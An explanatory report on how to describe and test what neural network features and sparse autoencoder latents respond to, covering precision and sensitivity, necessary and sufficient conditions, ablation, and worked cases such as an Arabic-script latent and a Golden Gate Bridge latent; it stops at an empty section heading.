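# Reporting What a Neural Network Feature Responds To: Necessary Conditions, Boundary Cases and Confusable Inputs

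## Features, their descriptions, and what a description can get wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network computes by analyzing its internal activity. At each layer, the network represents each piece of its input, such as a text token (a word or part of one) or an image patch, as a long list of numbers. Researchers search these lists for features, which are directions or units in the network whose activations they interpret as signals about the input. For example, a feature's activation might be high on Arabic text and zero elsewhere. The activation is the feature's value at one token or image position, and the feature is active there when that value exceeds a stated threshold, often zero.

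People can't interpret a feature from a bare number, so researchers attach a description to each one, which is a sentence or structured statement of what the feature responds to. Engineers who build a monitor on a feature, or use it to steer a model, usually work from the description. Most descriptions are based on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Those inputs are a poor guide to what an input must contain to activate the feature, when the feature stays inactive, and which similar inputs also activate it.

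### Neurons and sparse autoencoder latents

The simplest feature is a neuron, a single coordinate of one layer's output. Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to find them, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesis is that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own weighted combination of neurons. If so, the units worth describing are these combinations, called directions, which researchers do have to find.

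The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder and the decoder of the standard version as follows:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

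Here x is the list of d numbers that the model produces at one token in the chosen layer. W_enc is the encoder matrix, with n rows and d columns, where n is the size of the dictionary and usually far exceeds d. The vector b_pre (d numbers) shifts x before encoding and is added back at the end, and b_enc (n numbers) gives each dictionary entry its own offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result z holds n activations, most of them zero. W_dec, with d rows and n columns, maps z to x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. λ sets how strongly the penalty favours having few active entries.

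An SAE latent is one entry of z. For latent i, the encoder computes z_i = max(0, w_i · (x − b_pre) + b_i), where w_i is row i of W_enc and b_i is entry i of b_enc. So the row w_i determines when the latent is active. Column i of W_dec determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues call this column the feature's direction, and it need not point the same way as w_i.

Gao and colleagues also train a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero. Under this TopK rule, whether a latent is active depends on the values of the other latents. A latent with a raw value of 2 stays active at a token where fewer than k others exceed 2, and is set to zero where k or more do. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies TopK at evaluation time without assuming that every pretrained SAE natively uses it. The same latent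 can therefore be active under one protocol and inactive under another, so a claim about when it is active needs to state the rule as well as the threshold.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that SAE latents are learned approximations of the model, not parts of it. If a neuron doesn't activate on an input that its description covers, the description is wrong, but if an SAE latent doesn't activate, either the description is wrong or the SAE may have learned a latent that misses some of the relevant inputs. We can't tell which from the activations alone.

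### How a description comes about

The standard way to describe a feature is to collect examples that activate it, find the pattern they share, and use that pattern as the label. A person can find the pattern, but dictionaries can have millions of latents, so researchers now use language models for this step. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started this line of work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2.

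Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure for interpreting SAE latents. They run the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For a given latent, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, emphasise the activating tokens, and list the activation strengths after each excerpt. They give these excerpts to Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, which returns a short interpretation. For a latent with excerpts such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the interpretation was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Another model then scores the interpretation. They put the cost of writing interpretations at $200 per million features.

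A feature's label depends on which excerpts the describer reads. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the top activating examples are often concise and specific, but fit those examples and miss the rest of the distribution. Drawing examples evenly from the deciles of the activation range can instead produce a label too broad to mean much. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with neurons, many of which seem to respond to one thing until someone reads the weaker activations.

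Descriptions have two limits however good the excerpts are, and OpenAI acknowledges both in its summary of the GPT-2 work. They state only a correlation, so even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on text unlike the sample. They also cover only a neuron's relation to the input and leave out its effects later in the network.

### Why activating examples fit rival descriptions

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a toy example of a neuron that is active only on pets. The example has six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In this report's version, the describer sees only the two pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, which are the two dogs, both lying on a living-room carpet.

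Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and we have seen it activate on two pictures of dogs on carpets. "Dog", "pet", "animal" and "indoor scene" all fit both pictures, and would fit further pictures of dogs on carpets just as well. But "dog" is too narrow, "animal" is too broad, and "indoor scene" describes a cue that happened to accompany the dogs. A picture of a cat rules out "dog" because the neuron is active without a dog. A bear rules out "animal" because the neuron is inactive. An empty living room rules out "indoor scene" because the neuron is inactive, and so does a dog on a beach, because the neuron is active. Most of these pictures would never appear in a list of top activations, and the bear and the living room could not, because the neuron is inactive on them.

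The same faults occur with real features. Gao and colleagues report a neuron, found during the GPT-2 project, that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description covering every instance of "stop" still earned a high score. They expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stylised analysis in which latents that look like "reasoning" features may concentrate on surface cues correlated with reasoning text.

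Three kinds of input can help a tester choose between rival descriptions of a feature. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one property, such as the same dog on a carpet and on a beach, and it shows whether that property changes the activation. A confusable input resembles the described pattern but isn't an instance of it, such as a wolf when the description is "pet". The feature may or may not be active on it. A close negative is an input on which the feature is inactive, chosen for its similarity to activating examples rather than at random. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to search for close negative sentences because, they say, automatic explanations tend to be too broad.

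A boundary case is an input just inside or just outside the set of inputs that activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for DNA sequences that has both kinds. It may not activate on the first few tokens of a sequence, but it does activate on the punctuation before the letters in 5'-TCT, even though that punctuation is not DNA. A neighbouring feature is another feature in the same dictionary with a similar direction or similar activating inputs. The dictionary containing the DNA latent also has a latent for Arabic script that misses the prefix "al-" in several examples, and a second Arabic latent that activates in exactly those places.

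### Necessary, sufficient, and a table of counts

A necessary condition is a property the input has whenever the feature is active. A sufficient condition is a property that activates the feature whenever the input has it. For the pet neuron, "animal" is necessary but not sufficient, and "dog" is sufficient but not necessary. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description as both a necessary and a sufficient condition, meaning that the neuron activates on all the strings the description picks out and no others. Few features meet that standard exactly, so testers measure how far each condition holds by sorting inputs into four cells.

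| | Input fits the description | Input does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | A | B |
| Feature inactive | C | D |

Necessity concerns the top row. Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, P(fits given active), or A / (A + B). If the condition is truly necessary, B is empty and precision is 1. Sufficiency concerns the left-hand column. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature, P(active given fits), or A / (A + C). If the condition is truly sufficient, C is empty and sensitivity is 1. For the six pictures the counts come out like this:

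| Description | A | B | C | D | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The broad description has the low sensitivity because the neuron is fixed and only the description varies. Widening the description from "pet" to "animal" adds pictures on which the neuron does not fire, and all of them fall in C. Precision alone cannot detect this, since even "picture" would have a precision of 1.

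Oikarinen and colleagues classify a description based on a correlated cue as too broad. They assume that every input that activates the feature has the cue, but only some inputs with the cue activate the feature. This is true within the top examples, but across all inputs a cue can fail both ways. With "indoor scene", the dog on the beach goes into B because it activates the feature without matching the description, and the empty living room goes into C because it matches the description without activating the feature.

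The counts also depend on the activation threshold. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the tokens used to train Bricken and colleagues' model but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent is active, a precision of 0.81. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Raising the threshold increases precision but excludes any Arabic tokens with weaker activations.

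The way the tester gathers inputs also affects the measured scores. Suppose that in a million tokens, 1,000 fit a description, 1,000 activate the feature, and 500 do both. Precision and sensitivity are then both 0.5. If the tester randomly draws 500 active tokens and 500 inactive ones, about 250 of the active tokens will fit the description, so the estimate of precision is sound. But only 500 of the 999,000 inactive tokens fit, so the sample will contain an average of 0.25 of them. Most such samples contain none, which makes sensitivity appear perfect. Estimating sensitivity from a half-and-half sample therefore requires reweighting it to match the original proportions of active and inactive tokens.

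The literature uses "specificity" inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues use it to mean precision, or how often the context is present when the feature is on, and this is its usual meaning in papers on features. In statistics, specificity is the true-negative rate, D / (B + D), the share of non-fitting inputs on which the feature is inactive. This is nearly always close to 1 for a rare feature. In the million tokens above it is 0.9995, although half of the activations fall outside the description. The judging prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses "specificity" for a 1-to-5 rating of how clear and definite the description's wording is, and it includes only activating examples.

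Which quantity is called "precision" and which "recall" also depends on whether the description or the activation is treated as the truth. Huang, Gao and Oikarinen and their colleagues treat the description as the prediction and the activation as the truth, so their precision is P(active given fits) and their recall is P(fits given active). Oikarinen and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and show that the opposite one swaps the two. Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for GPT-4's descriptions of 300 high-scoring neurons. In the terms used here, the sensitivity is 0.64 and the precision 0.50. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity is close to the one in the table but doesn't use the description. It is the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

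### Necessary on one input, necessary on all

"Necessary" can describe a single input or every input, and the two claims require different evidence. Suppose a neuron is active on a sentence containing "don't stop" and turns off when "don't" is deleted. This shows that "don't" was necessary on that input, but not that it is necessary on every input. The neuron is also active on "can't stop", which refutes the general claim but leaves the result on the first sentence intact. A better candidate for a general condition might be a negated verb before "stop", though another counterexample could refute that too.

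No finite sample can prove the general claim because, as Huang and colleagues note, a description picks out an infinite set of strings, which an experiment can only approximate with a finite one. A sample can still limit how common the exceptions are. If 40 activating inputs drawn at random all have the property, up to about 7% of activating inputs could still lack it, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit assumes a random draw, so a sample of the 40 top activations would not show how common exceptions are among weaker ones.

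### Removing part of the input, removing the feature

Deleting "don't" is an input ablation, in which the tester deletes, masks or replaces part of the input to see whether the feature stays active. Gao and colleagues automate this for SAE latents. They start with a text that activates the latent, find the shortest suffix that still does so, then replace the tokens in the remaining positions with padding to learn which ones matter. They measure the effect on the latent's own activation.

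In a feature ablation, the tester keeps the input the same, sets the feature to zero or another fixed value, and looks for changes in the model's output. Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script latent to zero across a whole passage, then ran the rest of the model. In the passage they show, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop.

Both procedures are called ablation and both support claims of necessity, so their results are easy to confuse. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses paired ablation interventions to test features for "causal necessity", meaning whether the model's behavior depends on the feature. A necessary condition, as defined above, is something the input must have for the feature to activate. Showing one kind of necessity does not establish the other. Paulo and colleagues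 found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Conversely, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-2 XL neurons with confident descriptions of their inputs carried the described concepts through to the output.

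## Stating what the feature responds to so that tests can refute it

A condition has to be precise before anyone can check whether it is necessary or sufficient. Researchers usually give features short labels such as "Arabic" or "Golden Gate Bridge", which are too vague for any result to refute. If the Arabic feature is weakly active on a comma in a Russian sentence, the label may be wrong, the activation may be too weak to count, or commas may be an exception the labeler would accept. The tester therefore has to decide in advance what counts as one input, how high the activation must be to count, how to combine activations over a passage, which corpus to use, and how to sample from it.

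Most of this practice comes from two studies at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues tested features that respond to patterns a program can recognise, such as Arabic script. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested features for concepts that no simple program can recognise, and used a language model as the judge.

### Choices to fix before testing

An SAE latent has an activation at every token, but descriptions are often about passages or topics. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits every character of some script into two tokens, and a feature is active only on the second token of each pair. The feature's sensitivity is 0.5 if the unit is the token, and 1 if the unit is the character or the passage. Precision also depends on the unit. The DNA latent's activation on the punctuation before a sequence is an error if we count tokens,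 but not if we count passages. The unit can also be an image. Templeton and colleagues found that features learned from text alone also activate on matching pictures, but they picked the pictures by hand, so we can't infer how often this happens.

An activation threshold needs a scale. If we halve a latent's activation and double its decoder column, the reconstruction stays the same, so "above 5" means nothing until we know the column's length. Bricken and colleagues fix every column at length 1, while Templeton and colleagues let the length vary and multiply each activation by it. The penalty on total activation also makes SAEs systematically underestimate nonzero activations, which Templeton and colleagues call shrinkage. A threshold from one dictionary may therefore be wrong for another. Stating the threshold as a fraction of the feature's maximum activation helps, but a larger sample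 may contain a higher maximum.

A claim about passages also needs a rule for combining each passage's token activations into one number. Suppose a feature reaches 6 on one token of a 20-token passage and is zero on the rest. With a threshold of 5, the feature counts as active if the rule takes the maximum, which is 6, but not if it takes the mean, which is 0.3. Taking the maximum also produces more false alarms in long passages. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, a false alarm will occur in about 2% of 20-token passages and 39% of 500-token passages.

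Precision depends heavily on how rare the described pattern is in the corpus. The corpus also limits the scope of the claim. Templeton and colleagues drew their text examples from two public datasets, the Pile and Common Crawl, which contain none of the human–assistant dialogues used to fine-tune the model. They warn that the examples may not clearly show features that specialise in such dialogues.

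The last choice is how to sample across activation levels. Because weaker activations often reveal that a neuron is polysemantic, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One author, who did not know whether an example came from a feature or a neuron, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale. The scale covered confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and its consistency with the activations and with the feature's effects on output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Stronger intervals were more consistent with the interpretations than weaker ones.

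Sampling equally from equal-width intervals can misstate a description's precision, because most activations may fall in the lowest interval. Suppose 90% of a feature's activations are weak and 20% of those fit the description, while all of the strong ones fit. A sample with equal numbers of weak and strong examples gives a precision of 60%, but the true figure is 28%. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, recommends printing each interval's share of all activations next to its examples, which would let readers correct the estimate themselves.

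In their automated scoring, Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each example by how common such activations are in the dataset. But their features were typically active on one token in a thousand to one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to random tokens on which the feature was inactive. A description could then score well by predicting zero almost everywhere. Reporting precision separately for each interval, along with the interval's share of activations, avoids both problems.

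### The Arabic-script feature

The feature A/1/3450 is latent 3450 in one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on transformer A, a one-layer language model. It responds to text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so the claim they tested is about Arabic script rather than the Arabic language. They acknowledge that they picked this feature and a few others for ease of analysis.

To test the claim they needed a way to decide whether a token is in Arabic script without looking at the feature. They call this a computational proxy. It gives each string s that ends at the token a score:

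score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

P(s) is the probability of the string in the dataset, which they estimate by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. They get the numerator from Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic script) = P(Arabic script | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic script)

Substituting this into the score cancels P(s) and leaves log [ P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) ]. They set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in the string belongs to the Unicode blocks for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character doesn't. If P(Arabic script) is 0.0013, the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second, using natural logarithms. The proxy is therefore in effect a yes-or-no test for whole characters. When a token is only part of a character, they sample occurrences of the token and use the fraction that come from Arabic script. A feature's activation may also depend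 on earlier tokens, so they score strings of different lengths ending at the same token and keep the highest score.

Under this proxy, the feature's precision is 81% overall, 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens, so even 25% is about 190 times the base rate. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the proxy counts punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

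We can use the same figures to see how much the corpus matters. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an active token is Arabic = odds that any token is Arabic × P(active | Arabic) / P(active | not Arabic)

The left-hand side is 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3. The odds for any token are about 0.0013, so the last ratio is roughly 3,300. If that ratio stays fixed, the feature's precision would be about 0.30 in a corpus with a tenth as much Arabic, and above 0.99 in one that is 10% Arabic. The feature would be the same in all three cases, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without the base rate.

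We can't work out sensitivity from precision alone either. If the feature were active on 0.10% of all tokens, its sensitivity would be 0.81 × 0.10 / 0.13, or 0.62. If it were active on 0.05%, it would be 0.31. To measure precision and sensitivity together, Bricken and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.74 over 40 million tokens between the feature's activation and the proxy, which they convert to yes or no at a score of zero. We can't tell from a correlation which of the two is low. For two rare yes-or-no variables, it is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity, so values of 0.81 and 0.68 would give 0.74 whichever one was the precision. The feature's activation isn't yes or no, so its size also affects the correlation.

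The individual misses are more informative. A/1/3450 misses some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, which latent A/1/3134 covers. It also misses parts of characters, because the tokenizer splits many Arabic characters in two. The letter ث, for example, becomes the byte tokens \xd8 and \xab. A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last token of such a character, and A/1/3399 is active on the first. So several latents cover Arabic script between them, and a claim that A/1/3450 alone responds to all of it would be false at the token level.

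When a feature and its proxy disagree, the proxy may be wrong. The proxy for DNA accepts only strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and its correlation with the DNA feature is 0.8. In the examples of disagreement that Bricken and colleagues show, all but two were DNA sequences that the proxy missed, for instance because of a space between triplets. The proxy for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, has a correlation of only 0.38 with its feature. They attribute this mostly to the proxy being too broad, since it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. A tester who treated these proxies as the truth would have counted the proxies' errors against both features.

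A parallel study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used an even simpler test. It counted how often each token appears in each range of a feature's activation. For one feature, nearly all the tokens at the higher activations were apostrophes, but the feature is not active on all apostrophes. "Apostrophe" is therefore close to a necessary condition for that feature but not a sufficient one. The method works only for features that respond to a small set of tokens.

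Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the Arabic feature. Setting it to zero worsened the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens where the activation was strong and, to a lesser extent, where it was about half as strong. The only tokens the feature had made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. These results support the claim that the feature helps the model predict Arabic script, but they don't make the claim about which inputs activate it more precise.

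Two further comparisons suggest that the feature isn't an accident of one dictionary. The neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, has a latent whose activations correlate with those of A/1/3450 at 0.91.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

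Unicode has no block for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A text can refer to the bridge without naming it, in any language, and a search for the name would miss those references. Templeton and colleagues faced this problem with the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, for which they trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One latent in the largest dictionary, 34M/31164353, is most strongly active on references to the bridge. They replaced the computational proxy with a rubric and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, apply it to about 1,000 of the feature's activations:

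| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

After checking a number of the ratings by hand, they plotted how often each score occurred at each activation level. Claude 3 Opus rated the strongly activating inputs as highly consistent with the description. Scores fell at weaker activations, where the texts included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

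The rubric measures precision on a graded scale. To get a single number, the tester must decide whether a score of 2 counts as a fit, and for some features this choice could matter more than the threshold. The rubric does not measure sensitivity, because the judge sees only texts that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues say sensitivity was harder to measure, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way and because many features may represent something narrower than their label.

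*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers a basic check of its Golden Gate Bridge feature, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, with any English in parentheses removed. On every sentence shown, the feature had the highest average activation of all features. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to the English name, but opening sentences of encyclopedia articles are about as central as examples get. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests an easy addition, which is to search a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation on each occurrence.

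Templeton and colleagues also set the feature to 10 times its maximum activation throughout a conversation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows the feature's influence at a value far above any in the dataset, but we can't infer from it what the feature's ordinary activations mean, especially the weak ones.

### What weak activations mean

The disagreement over the Golden Gate Bridge label is mostly about the weak activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own rubric, the label is irrelevant to the text at a median activation. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid" and estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the label fits less than 10% of activations.

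Templeton and colleagues were aware of the pattern and list several possible explanations, without testing which is right. These explanations lead us to expect different things, so a tester could try to separate them:

| Possible explanation of weak activations | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model is unsure whether the concept is present | Ambiguous mentions, such as "the bridge across the bay", activate the feature weakly, and clarifying them raises the activation |
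| The feature also responds to related concepts, but less | A clear mention of Alcatraz activates it weakly, and further clarification makes no difference |
| The SAE has not separated the features cleanly | A different dictionary for the same model has a matching latent with different weak activations |
| Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another | The weak activations occur on texts that strongly activate the overlapping features, whatever their topic |
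| The description is slightly wrong | A revised description fits the weak activations without losing the strong ones |

More than one of them may be right for a given feature. Bricken and colleagues report that the second Arabic latent, from the retrained transformer, is more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1. This is a small piece of evidence, but some of the weak activity on other text probably comes from the particular model or dictionary and not from the feature's meaning. For the transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, weak activations include instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. This is only one example, but it looks more like a loose generalisation of "a way through" than like noise.

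Templeton and colleagues argue that the weakest activations don't matter much. Rounding small activations to zero can improve precision at low activations without substantially worsening the SAE's reconstruction, and the largest activations have the most effect on the model. The claim about the largest activations is best supported in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores grows in proportion to its activation, apart from a normalisation step. Bricken and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive argument for it in larger models.

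Precision can take size into account by weighting activations by their strength, as Bricken and colleagues do in one of their plots and as a reply to the critique also proposes. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of 0.1 on irrelevant text and 10 activations of 0.8 on text that fits. Its precision is 10% by count and 8 / (9 + 8), or 47%, by weight. The weighted figure better reflects what the feature contributes to the model, while the count matters to someone who wants an alarm each time the feature is active. The critique points out that an alarm based on a feature for errors in code would go off on many things that aren't errors at a low threshold and would miss some errors at a high one. A report can serve both readers by giving precision at several thresholds, along with the share of activations above each one.

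### What later work changed

The biggest change has been in scale. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, researchers can describe whole dictionaries of features instead of a few easy ones. They have also varied how they sample examples. Paulo and colleagues, for example, sample from deciles, which hold equal numbers of activations, whereas the Anthropic studies used intervals of equal width.

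Later researchers have also worked on the gap in sensitivity and on the form of the description. Some sensitivity tests, such as Tian and colleagues', need no description, and some researchers now split descriptions into separate components. But the basic approach from 2023 and 2024 remains useful. Where a proxy such as the Unicode check exists, it is still preferable to a language model's judgement, because anyone can rerun it and its errors are easy to find.

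A more basic objection applies to both the older and newer methods. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that ranking features by how well we can explain their activations on training data assumes that each feature has a single meaning. If a feature responds to two unrelated things and the description covers only one, a judge will score activations on the other as failures, and the tester may dismiss them as noise. Reading the failures together before discarding them can show whether they share a pattern that belongs in the description as an alternative condition.

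### From a label to a claim

The label "Arabic feature" can now become something that a test could refute:

> This claim is about latent A/1/3450 of the stated dictionary, which uses ReLU and decoder columns of length 1 and gives one activation per token. The necessary condition is that when the activation is above 5, the token is part of Arabic-script text, including punctuation inside it, at least 95% of the time. The sufficient condition is that when a token completes an Arabic-script character and is not part of the prefix "al-", the activation is above 0 at least 90% of the time. In the known weak range, just above 0, only about a quarter of active tokens are in Arabic script. The claim applies to tokens drawn at random from the Pile and does not cover Arabic written in Latin letters.

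The two conditions use different thresholds because a claim that used 5 for both would probably fail on sensitivity. The published 98% supports the 95% figure, but the 90% figure is a guess that a test might well refute.

The tester can also say in advance what would refute the claim. If the necessary condition holds, a random sample of 200 tokens with activations above 5 should contain about 10 non-Arabic tokens or fewer. Twenty or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so the tester could reasonably reject the claim at that point. The sample has to be new, especially for the sufficient condition, because the exception for "al-" came from looking at misses. With enough such exceptions, any description will fit the examples that suggested them.

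For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the same template needs a judge in place of the Unicode check. The necessary condition might be that Claude 3 Opus, using the four-point rubric, gives a score of 3 to at least 90% of texts on which the activation is above half its maximum in a stated sample. That claim includes the judge, the wording of the rubric and the passing score, because changing any of them could change the result even if the feature stayed the same.

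## Finding necessary conditions by changing one thing in the input

A sample of activating inputs can't show whether the feature depends on a property or the property merely accompanies one that it depends on. If 90% of the sampled inputs that activate the "don't stop" neuron are song lyrics, "song lyric" looks almost as necessary as the negation. To tell the two apart, the tester has to change one and keep the other the same.

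### From a candidate property to a paired test

For the "stop" neuron, the procedure could go like this:

1. Collect activating inputs at several activation levels, and some inactive inputs as well. These are the carriers, meaning the texts that the tester will edit.
2. List the properties that might matter, such as the word "stop", a negation before it, the contracted form of the negation, and the topic.
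3. For each property, write a second version of each carrier that differs in that property only. "We don't stop" becomes "We do stop" to test the negation, and "We do not stop" to test the contraction.
4. Run both versions through the model and record both activations at the same word, here "stop".
5. Repeat this over many carriers, then report the average paired difference and the share of pairs that cross the activation threshold, in each direction.

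The paired difference for carrier i is d_i = a(with the property) − a(without it), where a is the activation. We also need the share of crossings because the size of the difference doesn't determine whether the activation crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 1, an edit that lowers the activation from 9 to 6 gives a difference of 3 and no crossing, while an edit that lowers it from 1.2 to 0.8 gives a difference of 0.4 and a crossing. Strong carriers therefore dominate the average, while most crossings come from weak ones, so it helps to report both numbers separately for each level of starting activation.

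If removing a property from an input turns the feature off, this shows only that the property was necessary in that input. The property is not necessary in general if the feature stays active on even one input after the property is cleanly removed. Adding the property to an input where the feature is inactive tests sufficiency instead.

The number of carriers limits how much we can conclude. If 38 of 40 active carriers turn off, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that turn off runs from about 83% to 99%. The interval assumes 40 independent draws, but 40 copies of one template with different names are closer to a single draw.

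Testing with only one carrier sentence can hide what a latent responds to. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for SAE latents that track singular and plural in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One latent responded specifically to plural nouns for humans, but a tester who used only "The child plays" and "The children play" might conclude that it responds to plural nouns in general. Another latent helps choose plural verbs only when other words stand between the subject and the verb, so a tester using only this pair would miss it.

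The place of the edit also matters. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at a token can't depend on later tokens. If an edit after "stop" seems to change the activation at "stop", there is a bug in the tester's code.

### Edits and their side effects

There are several ways to remove a property from a text, and each has side effects that can be mistaken for an effect of the property.

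| Edit | "We don't stop" becomes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "We stop" | Later tokens move, and many sentences become ungrammatical |
| Masking | "We", padding, "stop" | The model may never have seen a string like this in training |
| Substitution | "We do stop" | The new word brings properties of its own, here emphasis |
| Paraphrase | "We keep going" | Several words change, including the one where the feature was active |
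| Shortening the context | "don't stop" | Distant evidence disappears, and the remaining tokens move |

Unnatural input is hard to avoid even with careful instructions. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contains sentence pairs for 145 linguistic phenomena, and its guidelines required both sentences to be grammatical. One of its pairs for suffixes that form verbs is "He was able to stabilize the situation" and "He was able to stable the situation". The edit removes the suffix but also breaks the grammar, so a latent that is active only on grammatical sentences would look like a suffix latent. Another pair replaces "solidify" with "make" and puts "solid" at the end of the sentence, which keeps the grammar intact but changes the word order. It may be impossible to change some properties without changing something else.

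Tokenization can add differences between two inputs that a reader of the text can't see. In Pythia's vocabulary "uphold" is one token, but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Switching between them therefore changes the number of tokens and introduces two unrelated words along with the singular ending. Solinsky and Pakhomov avoided this by keeping only words whose singular and plural forms are both single lowercase tokens with a leading space. They also dropped words like "houses", which can be a noun or a verb. This left 367 verb pairs and 1,700 noun pairs. Within each test set, they gave all the sentences the same number of tokens. Their results may not hold for the rarer words that the tokenizer splits.

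The more two texts differ, the more properties change by accident. *CE-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for SAE latents with 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in each pair, written by GPT-4.1, share a subject but differ widely in perspective, context or implication. If a latent activates differently on the two stories, it distinguishes them, but they differ in too many ways to tell why. The same problem affects "reasoning" features selected by contrasting reasoning text with other text. Many of these are better explained as linguistic correlates, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). Testers can expose such correlates by token injection, which adds the suspected cue words to unrelated text.

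The main protection against side effects is to include control edits, which should leave the activation unchanged if the description is right. For the "stop" neuron, the tester could change "We" to "They", or mask an irrelevant word about as far from "stop" as "don't" is. If masking "don't" lowers the activation by 4.0 on average and masking an irrelevant word lowers it by 1.5, then roughly 2.5 of the drop comes from removing the negation and the rest from the masking itself.

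A more specific control keeps the suffix but makes the sentence ungrammatical in another way, as in "He was able to stabilize situation." If the latent is also inactive on this sentence, its inactivity on "stable the situation" is not evidence that it needs the suffix.

Using more than one kind of edit also helps, because their side effects differ. Masking keeps the other tokens in place but produces an odd string, while substitution produces a normal string but adds a new word. If deletion, masking and two different substitutions all turn the feature off, and the control edits don't, it's hard to think of an artefact that would explain all the results.

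### The code-error and addition features

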